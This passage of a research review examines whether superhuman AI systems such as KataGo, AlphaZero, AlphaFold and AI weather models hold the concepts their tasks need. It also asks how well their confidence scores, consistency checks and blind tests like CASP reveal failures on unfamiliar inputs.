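### What remains of the April finding

The evidence supports the narrower claim that deterministic AI models forecast too few records and underestimate their intensity. A warning service that took GraphCast's forecasts at face value would miss many more records than one that used HRES, especially for wind. People might use GraphCast this way, so this is a real weakness even if it comes from what the model was trained to predict.

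AI ensembles gave better probabilities of record heat and cold than the leading physics-based ensemble in most of the 2022 comparisons, so the broader claim that AI weather models can't forecast beyond local records doesn't hold up for temperature. The question is still open for wind, particularly for the most extreme records and the longest lead times. None of these studies tested weather with no close precedent anywhere in the training data, so the AI ensembles' success on local records doesn't contradict FourCastNet's failure on hurricanes.

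## Whether superhuman systems hold the concepts their tasks need

One explanation for failures like KataGo's is that the system never learned the concept its task depends on. It learned cues that usually accompany the concept, and it fails when those cues are misleading. This missing-concept hypothesis would explain how a program can beat every professional at Go and still misjudge a group of stones that an amateur reads correctly.

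If a model relies on a cue that disagrees with the concept on only one training input in 100,000, it looks nearly perfect in training. But it could fail on every new input if the cue and the concept always disagree outside the training data.

Stockfish probably relied on counting pieces when it evaluated Penrose's chess position. The side with extra pieces usually wins, so the count is an excellent cue, and Stockfish's evaluation of that position changed with the number of useless bishops.

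Anyone can explain a failure afterwards by naming a concept that the system must have lacked, so the hypothesis needs evidence beyond the failure itself. Researchers can look for the concept in the network's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. They can also change the input in ways that shouldn't matter and check whether the output stays the same. In the binding-site tests on co-folding models, researchers instead changed something that should matter, and the output often stayed the same.

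A missing concept doesn't always cause a failure, either. FourCastNet's storms violated gradient-wind balance even when it forecast Category 5 hurricanes fairly well.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games, so it can't have copied human concepts from human play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with probes. A probe is a small model that tries to predict a concept's value from a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces for a given position. If $z$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

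$$w\cdot z + b$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to match the concept's value on positions where the team already knows it. Each of AlphaZero's 20 main layers has 16,384 activations, but the training method pushed most of the weights in $w$ to zero. A probe this simple can't work out much chess by itself, so if it succeeds, the layer has probably done most of the work.

Some of the concepts, such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The team programmed another 116, mostly simpler features such as pins and forks. They took positions from 100,000 games in a chess archive. They scored most probes by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

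The probes recovered many of the concepts. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, $r^2$ was above 0.75 by the tenth layer. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look ahead a little even without search. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board, and a second training run of AlphaZero gave similar results. The probes did poorly on some features, mainly ones involving pawns.

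In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off, it predicted a score too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such captures, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently does.

### Why decoding a concept isn't enough

These results are evidence against the idea that superhuman programs rely only on crude cues. But a successful probe may have detected a cue instead of the concept. If the two match in 99.9% of positions from human games, a probe that detects the cue perfectly will give the right answer about the concept in 99.9% of them. Testing the probe on new positions from similar games doesn't help, because the cue and the concept match in those too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Telling the two apart requires positions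 like Penrose's, where they differ.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use, as KataGo's apparently did with the superko rule in the gift attack.

Altering a network's activations is a better test of whether it uses a concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took a standard set of chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme and found a direction in AlphaZero's activations that identified each theme. When they shifted the activations in that direction, the network chose correct moves more often, and the gain was largest for the directions that had identified their themes most accurately. So AlphaZero probably uses these concepts, at least in the kinds of positions found in puzzle collections.

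Altering a network can also reveal the range over which a concept works. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network's planned box movements appear as a trail in its activations. On an oversized 40 × 40 level, the trail faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. The network solved the level after the researchers adjusted its weights to make the trail extend further. A probe used on ordinary levels could have detected the plan without revealing its limited range.

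This kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. McGrath and colleagues warn that altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, in which case the later layers may compute nonsense. The right place to intervene may also vary. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the parts of a chess network that most affect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, lie deeper at higher skill levels.

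### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it had considered. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into a chosen line and an inferior one, they looked for a vector $v$ that solves

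$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The constraint makes $v$ a candidate for whatever was better about the chosen line, and the minimization keeps it simple.

The team next trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each candidate concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions that exemplified the same concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

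Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move exposed Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

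All four players improved, but each player's percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's positions and 24 of 52 after. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The experiment with the weaker version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and that version learned a concept faster from the concept's own examples than from random positions.

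This is fairly good evidence that AlphaZero has general ideas that strong players can learn from. But it misjudged many of the fortresses in Zahavy and colleagues' test, some of which people can judge at a glance, so a program can have advanced concepts and still lack a simple one.

### Equivalent chess positions

Nobody can directly check a superhuman program's evaluation of a difficult position. But if the program gives two equivalent positions different scores, at least one score is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this principle to test Leela, which scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play.

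Researchers compared a chess program's scores for positions before and after four changes. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the two sides' positions also makes no difference, as long as the other side is then to move. Playing the only legal move can't alter who is winning, and playing the program's own recommended move should hardly affect its score.

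| Change | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

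More search helped only gradually, with eight times as much reducing the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At 1,600 searched positions per evaluation, random sampling found score differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of rotated or reflected boards, while an algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the difference found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. Stockfish also failed some cases of each check.

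The rotation failures fit the missing-concept hypothesis, since a player who understands how the pieces move should evaluate a position the same way after the board is rotated. But the search may also have found a winning tactic in only one of the two versions. Leela's good result on exchanging sides is weak evidence that it understands that symmetry. Leela is based on AlphaZero's design, in which the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so its input format may handle most of the symmetry automatically.

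Passing these consistency checks wouldn't show that a program's concepts are sound. For example, an engine would pass if it wrongly scored Penrose's position as lost in every equivalent version.

### What goes wrong with the ring in Go

Tseng and colleagues believe that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. KataGo's developer thinks the networks fail because they learn a local test of whether a group is alive. A transformer-based program also loses games involving these shapes, so convolution alone can't explain why a network would learn such a test.

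Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgments, so neither side is likely to set a trap that exploits them. This is compatible with the developer's theory, since a local test would explain what the network gets wrong and self-play would explain why training didn't correct it. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, because versions of KataGo that trained on many rings still lost to new variants.

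KataGo's network may misjudge the liberties of large groups in general, not just rings. Wang and colleagues examined games from different stages of their adversary's training. About 40% of the way through, the adversary was already beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did so by capturing large groups that were nearly out of liberties, most of which were not rings. This attack failed when KataGo used a moderate amount of search, so rings may be the case that search has the most trouble correcting.

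Wang and colleagues also made pairs of almost identical positions, with a ring closed in one and open in the other. In one pair, they opened the ring by switching the color of a single stone, which changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves or which groups were alive. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so they fail a consistency check on the feature that the attack exploits.

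The difference was most visible in layer 26 of the network, which has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed across the entire board, while layer 25 showed nothing comparable. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on cyclic positions.

KataGo's network therefore seems to register whether a ring is closed, which is evidence against the claim that it fails to represent rings. It may instead treat a closed ring as a sign of safety. But these comparisons show only correlations. A stronger test would be to set those channels to their open-ring values and see whether KataGo then defends the ring.

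### AlphaFold's choice between two folds

Clore and colleagues found that AlphaFold's choice between two folds sometimes reduces to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features to a threshold.

A real protein's fold depends on energy, and each residue's contribution to that energy depends on the other residues. Two mutations might each be harmless alone but disruptive together. A weighted sum of features can't capture this unless one of the features describes the combination. If a sum without such a feature predicts the same fold as AlphaFold, AlphaFold is probably detecting signs of a fold rather than comparing energies.

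Clore and colleagues extended the classifier to identify some mutations that can switch a protein's fold and others that make AlphaFold predict the wrong structure. The wrong predictions are what we would expect under the missing-concept hypothesis, but AlphaFold's successes suggest that its cues often correspond to something real. This is early evidence, because they did not report how many proteins the classifier works on.

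### People's cues and blind spots

People rely on cues too. Schut and colleagues note that chess players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the center and securing the king early, which can bias the moves they consider. AlphaZero seems less bound by such rules and puts less weight on material. Even after studying its analysis, the grandmasters in the study often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. If having a concept meant never being misled by a cue, even grandmasters would lack most chess concepts.

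Disagreement with experts is also weak evidence of a missing concept. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) describes extracting patterns of stones that influence a Go network's evaluations. Professional players recognized some of the patterns, but others conflicted with their understanding of the game. A conflicting pattern could be a flaw in the network or a sound idea that people haven't discovered. Only play can show which it is, as it showed a flaw in KataGo when opponents captured its ring-shaped groups of stones.

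People and KataGo differ most clearly in how well they learn from a mistake. Tseng and colleagues note that players who understand the cyclic attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it, whereas training KataGo against one variant of the attack helped it little against the next.

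## Confidence scores as warnings of unfamiliar inputs

A wrong output does much less harm if it comes with a low confidence score. AlphaFold, KataGo and weather ensembles provide some measure of confidence, and people use it to decide which outputs to trust. These measures are often reliable on ordinary inputs, but it is less clear that confidence drops when an input is unlike the training data.

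### Calibration and three questions

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 1,000 outputs a 70% chance of being right, about 700 of them should be right. To check this, researchers sort outputs into bins by stated probability and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs fall in bin $b$, $c_b$ is their average stated probability, and $a_b$ is the fraction of them that are correct.

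To be useful, a confidence score should be calibrated and should also separate right outputs from wrong ones. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can have an excellent AUC and still be badly calibrated.

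People use confidence scores to judge three things: whether the output is accurate, whether the input is unlike the training data, and whether several models disagree about the input. One is not always a reliable guide to the others. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted a very long chain with no structural relatives, so an unfamiliar input can still give an accurate output. The five FourCastNet models trained without strong storms wrongly agreed that Hurricane Lee would weaken.

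### Where confidence comes from

AlphaFold's pLDDT comes from a small part of the network that learned to predict accuracy during training. For complexes of several chains, people mostly use another score, ipTM (interface predicted TM-score), which reflects how accurately AlphaFold expects to have placed the chains relative to each other. AlphaFold first predicts an error $e_{ij}$ for each pair of residues, which is how far off residue $j$ would be if residue $i$ were in the right place. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, give the formula that combines these errors:

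$$\text{ipTM} = \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\frac{1}{1+(e_{ij}/d_0)^2}$$

$D_i$ is the set of residues in the other chains, and $d_0$ is a distance that depends on their length. If every predicted error is half of $d_0$, every term is $1/1.25$ and ipTM is 0.8. Many users treat 0.8 as the cutoff for high confidence, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the predicted complex is right.

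The average also includes residues that are not involved in the interface. A long, floppy tail adds many terms near zero, so cutting it off raises the score. *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* reports that users often see this increase even when the predicted interaction stays the same.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning comes from its value output, which was trained on the results of self-play games. It therefore estimates who would win if both sides played like KataGo. In a weather ensemble, the measure of confidence is the spread of the forecasts, which ideally is about as large as the typical error of the ensemble's average.

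A trained confidence score is a model output, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as any other output. The score and the prediction also usually depend on the same internal features. If those features don't capture what is unusual about an input, the prediction can be wrong while the score stays high.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a tool marks some outputs as confident, and those outputs are right 95% of the time on familiar inputs but 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that it is confident equally often on both kinds. If a share $u$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, the overall reliability of its confident outputs is

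$$0.95(1-u) + 0.60u$$

The tool's reliability is 91.5% if a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar and 67% if four fifths are. A developer who tested it on the first mix could honestly advertise 91.5% reliability. A laboratory that mostly studies unusual proteins would get 67% from the same tool, and the confidence mark alone wouldn't show the difference.

### AlphaFold's confidence and X-ray data

In X-ray crystallography, researchers compute a map of where a crystal's electrons are and build a model of the protein to fit it. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 such maps. They made the maps without using the published structures and started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favored AlphaFold. Even so, the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86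 for the published structures.

The team also lined up each prediction with the published structure and measured how far apart the backbone atoms were. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error (ångströms) | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
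| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Pairs of laboratory structures | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score, pLDDT, is informative, since errors rise steadily as it falls. But even in the most confident group, one residue in ten was off by more than 2 ångströms. Some of this error comes from how the parts of a protein are arranged, whereas pLDDT is meant to measure only local accuracy. Warping the predictions to remove large-scale distortions reduced the median error of whole structures from 1.0 to 0.4 ångströms.

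Distortion doesn't explain the errors in side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the backbone. The team attached AlphaFold's side chains to the published backbones and looked only at residues with a pLDDT of at least 70. About 20% of the side chains had a different shape from the published one, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of laboratory structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Side chains of residues that the original publications had discussed by name, often because of their function, were incompatible just as often as the rest. These errors matter much more for fitting a drug into a pocket than for comparing overall folds.

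The same project also produced some of the best evidence in AlphaFold's favor. It began with 215 recent structures for which researchers had probably tried and failed to interpret the X-ray data using an existing model, a method that needs a close match. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions were close enough for 208 of them.

### Confidence in complexes

Sagadinov and colleagues tested ipTM on 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions of antibodies bound to their targets. It ranked the predictions well, with an AUC of about 0.93. But when the researchers read ipTM as the probability of a high-quality interface, it was off by an average of 33 percentage points. They corrected it by fitting a rising curve that converts each score into the success rate seen in cases with known structures. On later complexes of the same kind, the average error fell to about 1 point.

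Researchers fitted a correction curve to general protein complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database, but the correction didn't transfer reliably to other kinds of complexes.

| Standard for the interface | Calibration error of raw ipTM | Calibration error with the borrowed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Medium quality | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| High quality | 0.31 | 0.08 |

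For two of the three standards, the borrowed curve was worse than no correction. A new curve fitted to about 30 of the database complexes had lower calibration error than the raw score for all three. A laboratory with a few dozen solved structures of the kind it studies can therefore probably make its confidence scores much more trustworthy by fitting its own curve.

Confidence can also stay calibrated on new proteins without any such correction. In *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score*, Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy (2026) convert AlphaFold's predicted errors into the probability that two residues are in contact. They draw a sphere around one residue's predicted position, with the predicted error as its radius, and calculate how much of it lies within contact distance of the other residue. For pairs of proteins that were newer than AlphaFold's training data and had little similarity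 to anything in it, the probabilities closely matched the share of contacts that were real. They were less well calibrated for proteins bound to DNA or RNA, where 30 of 59 predictions had no correct contacts.

*Computational prediction resolves thousands of homooligomeric phage protein structures* reports another success, on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. Interface scores such as ipTM clearly separated 196 proteins that form pairs from 168 that don't, while pLDDT helped only modestly. The scores also followed a sensible pattern in *Integrating computational detection and experimental validation for rapid GFRAL-specific antibody discovery* (2025), where AlphaFold 3 gave most antibodies low scores for how they bind their target but scores of about 0.8 for how their own two chains fit together. Antibodies share a common architecture, but each binds its target differently.

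Some confident predictions are badly wrong. *PRETZEL* (2026) tested four models on 285 cyclic peptides, which are short protein chains closed into a ring. The correlation between ipTM, a confidence score, and error ranged from −0.36 to −0.51, so confidence accounted for only 13% to 26% of the variation in error. Many predictions with scores above 0.8 placed the peptide more than 5 ångströms from its true position. The score covered the whole complex, so a well-predicted receptor with several chains could raise it even when the peptide was misplaced.

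In *Exploring AlphaFold 3 for CD47 Antibody-Antigen Binding Affinity*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used AlphaFold 3 to predict 81 times how an antibody binds to the outer part of CD47, a cell-surface protein. In 53 runs, AlphaFold attached the antibody backwards, with its binding loops facing away from CD47. Only 23 runs gave a plausible arrangement, and these generally had lower confidence scores than the backwards ones. In the examples shown, the confidence score ipTM was 0.70 for a backwards arrangement and 0.60 for a plausible one.

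Nobody has determined the structure of this complex, but antibodies normally bind with those loops, so the backwards arrangement is very probably wrong. Both arrangements scored below the usual cutoff of 0.8, so a careful user would have trusted neither. But a user who simply picked the highest score would usually have chosen the backwards one. When the team added the part of CD47 that crosses the cell membrane, AlphaFold placed the antibody plausibly, but ipTM fell to 0.43. That drop may partly reflect the longer chain rather than lower confidence in the interface. Adding the same part did not fix the prediction for a related antibody.

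These cases are consistent with the AlphaFold 3 results. Its confidence scores fell slowly as Feldman and colleagues added damaging mutations, and they often stayed high after experimenters rewrote a binding site.

### KataGo's estimate in a losing game

Wang and colleagues used log loss to score KataGo's estimated chance of winning. If KataGo gave the actual result a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$. A 50% estimate gives a loss of 0.69 whoever wins, and a 99% estimate for the losing side gives a loss of 4.6.

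In games that the cyclic adversary won, KataGo's average loss in predicting the winner stayed high for most of the game and came close to its self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. KataGo's estimate is therefore much more accurate in the kind of game it learned from. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before settling on defeat, but by then a warning was of little use.

The estimate may have been correct for self-play, since an opponent with the same blind spot would probably have missed the attack too.

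The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. A second network trained on different games could therefore have provided a warning. But the adversary had learned by playing against KataGo, so only someone who had already found the weakness would have had that network.

### Ensemble spread in record heat

AI weather ensembles do better. Wessel and colleagues checked whether WeatherNext 2's probabilities of record heat in 2022 matched how often records occurred. In forecasts made three days ahead, records occurred 0.97 times as often as predicted. For the physics-based ensemble, they occurred 1.48 times as often as predicted, which is consistent with the large share of records that it missed entirely. At short range, its spread was also only 65% to 70% as large as its typical error.

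WeatherNext 2's errors grew with the spread of its forecasts, so a wide spread was a useful warning. But this weather broke only local records, so the result is weaker evidence about weather with no close precedent anywhere.

### Distance from the training data

Researchers can also measure directly how far an input is from the training examples. They can compare protein sequences, the chemistry of molecules, or the activations that inputs produce inside the network. Each of these methods assumes that the chosen distance reflects what makes an input hard for the model.

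*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic et al., 2026) tested this assumption on seven co-folding models, using the Runs N' Poses benchmark. The benchmark's similarity score predicted whether the top-ranked pose was correct with an average AUC of 0.771, slightly better than ipTM's 0.757. But computing that score requires the true pose. Simple comparisons of protein sequences or ligand chemistry, which a chemist could make in advance, were less informative.

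A more basic problem with distances inside a network is that the network may not have learned the features that set an unfamiliar input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its internal features to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so both produced similar features.

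Low confidence wasn't a reliable sign of unfamiliar images either. Across 14 larger classifiers, the team set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed it too. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of odd images helped it detect most other unfamiliar images. But this training cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled.

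Li and colleagues conclude that the approach is misconceived. Their argument is strongest for image classifiers facing a new kind of object, where none of the available labels is right. An unfamiliar Go position or protein does have a right answer, so people mainly need to know whether the output is accurate. The warning about features still applies, because a network can ignore the features that make an input unusual.

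### Disagreement between predictions

If several independently trained models give different answers, at least some of them are wrong. But their agreement is a sign of accuracy only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Models trained on the same data often do, as they did with Hurricane Lee. Li and colleagues add that more training data makes the possible models agree more closely, even about inputs unlike any in that data. Disagreement can therefore become a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows.

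Many weather ensembles vary the starting conditions and leave the model unchanged. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2025) ran three AI models from 50 slightly different starting states generated by each of four methods. The choice of model affected the quality of the ensemble more than the choice of method did. The ensembles were still less skillful than models designed to give probabilities. Varying the inputs shows how sensitive a forecast is to small errors in the observations, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes from every starting point.

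Agreement among repeated predictions from one co-folding model was surprisingly informative, however. Broster and colleagues took the 25 poses that each model generates for a complex and measured the distance $\delta$ from each pose to its three nearest neighbors. Their score is

$$S = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{\text{poses}}\ \sum_{\text{neighbors}}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

where the sums run over each of the 25 poses and its three neighbors, and distances are in ångströms. The score is 1 if every pose has three exact copies and 0 if no pose has a neighbor within 2 ångströms. Its average AUC was 0.866, well above ipTM's.

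| Complexes | Top pose right, ranked by agreement | Top pose right, ranked by ipTM |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tenth | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| Lowest-scoring tenth | 5.8% | 27.3% |

Agreement is therefore mainly better at identifying failures. It also worked on fairly unfamiliar complexes. The top pose was right in 82.4% of the 205 sets of predictions with high agreement but low similarity to the training data, compared with only 30.7% of the 212 sets with low agreement but high similarity. Still, in 36 of the 205 unfamiliar cases, the predictions agreed but the top pose was wrong.

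### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts how well molecules dissolve, and 99 measured molecules that the model didn't train on. The chemist calculates the model's error on each molecule and takes the 90th smallest error. Every new prediction then gets a range of plus or minus that amount.

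If the new molecule is from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although its prediction ranges will be wide. It requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change the probabilities.

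The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of the molecules are unfamiliar, ranges that contain the right answer for 95% of familiar molecules and 45% of unfamiliar ones still contain it for 90% of all molecules. If the unfamiliar share rises, the overall rate falls below 90% and the guarantee fails.

One remedy is to give more weight to measured cases that resemble the new ones. Ideally, a measured molecule $x$ gets the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$, which is how much more common such molecules are in the new setting than in the old one. This assumes that the link between molecule and answer hasn't changed, and that every kind of molecule in the new setting also appears among the old cases. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that the weights become unstable when the two settings overlap little. Their method can restrict its ranges to molecules with enough overlap. On tests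 of molecular properties, it cut the gap between promised and actual success rates by more than half compared with existing methods.

*Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) assumes instead that only the mix of answers changes. For example, a new collection might contain more molecules that dissolve poorly, but they would be similar to the poorly soluble ones measured before. With this kind of change, reweighting restored much of the lost reliability on a solubility dataset without retraining the model. It wouldn't necessarily help with a new class of molecules.

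For protein structures, *CalPro* (2026) seeks a minimum success rate that holds for any new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. It notes that the usual guarantees of this kind are too loose to be useful for deep networks. Users must still judge how far the new proteins might be from the old ones, which is hardest for the least familiar proteins.

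## Blind tests on results not yet known

A confidence score comes from the same model it is meant to check. Comparing predictions with laboratory results or real weather is a more independent check, but only if the model and its developers couldn't have used those results beforehand. A blind test ensures this by collecting predictions before the predictors know the results.

### Why published data flatter a model

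A published result may already be in a model's training data. *A generic residue-numbering system for microbial rhodopsins* gives a mild example for a family of light-sensitive proteins. The models' average backbone error was 0.61 ångströms on 41 structures they might have trained on, and 0.80 on 27 structures that postdate the training data. Both errors are small, but someone who checked only the older structures would have underestimated the error on the newer ones by about a quarter.

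A test that excludes the training data can still overstate a model's accuracy, because developers also make choices after seeing test scores. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model on the same 100 cases, and each version has a true success rate of 70%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average around 78% by luck alone. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. The answers in Runs N' Poses are public, so developers could tune newer models to that benchmark in the same way.

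Keeping the answers hidden prevents both problems. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) credits three long-running challenges with establishing this principle: CASP for molecular structures, CAPRI for protein complexes and SAMPL for properties such as binding strength.

### One round of CASP

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Its 17th round took place in 2026, and CASP (2026) describes the procedure:

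1. The organizers ask laboratories for molecules whose structures they expect to make public soon. The last day for suggestions was July 10.
2. From late April to the end of July, the organizers release the sequences and keep the structures hidden. For protein complexes, they also withhold the number of copies of each chain at first, then release the target again with that information.
3. Groups submit their predicted structures before each target's deadline. Automated servers typically get about three days.
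4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. They can't compete in the part they judge, and a group that doesn't describe its methods gets no recognition from them.

The main score for a single protein, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions when the predicted structure is lined up with the experimental one.

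AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 was convincing largely because the test was blind, so the system couldn't have copied the answers and its developers couldn't have tuned it to them. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the best scores for each target rose above 90 that year, close to the limit set by errors in the laboratory structures.

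### What the 2024 and 2026 rounds found

In 2024, CASP16 received more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets. Results varied widely by type of target.

| Type of target | Number | Result in CASP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein complexes | 40 | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains, taking the best prediction for each target |
| Antibodies and similar proteins bound to their targets | 8 | Poor scores on three |
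| RNA | 42 | Almost all predictions poor without a related known structure |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | 10 | Five partial successes, only one with accurate structures of previously unknown shapes |
| Proteins with drug-like ligands | 228 | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 ångström, average nearly 2 |

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports no single-protein target whose overall fold every group got wrong. Most of the remaining errors were in details, but one more serious failure involved a piece of a bird virus's protein, cut off partway through its second section. In the laboratory structure, the leftover part of that section folds back and joins a sheet, but most groups predicted a long helix, as AlphaFold 3 did for the uncut protein. The assessors suspect that the cut changed the shape and that current methods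 are insensitive to such changes. That fits the mutation tests on AlphaFold, and here a laboratory structure shows that the prediction was wrong.

Protein complexes were much harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies are especially hard because an antibody and its target don't evolve together, so the alignments contain few clues about how they fit. One group did unusually well on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with physics-based docking.

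RNA is probably difficult partly because there are far fewer known structures to learn from. The best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones.

The ligand results look better. They come from four sets of complexes that the drug companies Roche and Idorsia had kept private. The organizers ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison, and it beat every group that entered. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is good enough for chemists, who would probably want errors below 1 ångström. AlphaFold 3 achieved that only about half the time. For almost every complex, though, at least one group had an accurate pose, so accurate predictions were possible for most of the complexes AlphaFold 3 got wrong.

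Groups also had to predict how strongly the ligands bind. The rank correlation with the measurements was 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs of ligands in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them the laboratory structures didn't help, so wrong poses were not the main obstacle.

All four sets involve well-studied proteins, and many of the ligands contain fragments that already appear in public structures. The only target with a new class of ligand came from CACHE, a series of challenges in which teams propose molecules that might bind to a protein and a laboratory tests them. One group predicted that ligand's pose accurately. CACHE resembles the start of a drug project more than CASP does, because its teams must find a molecule that binds, while CASP entrants already know that the ligand binds.

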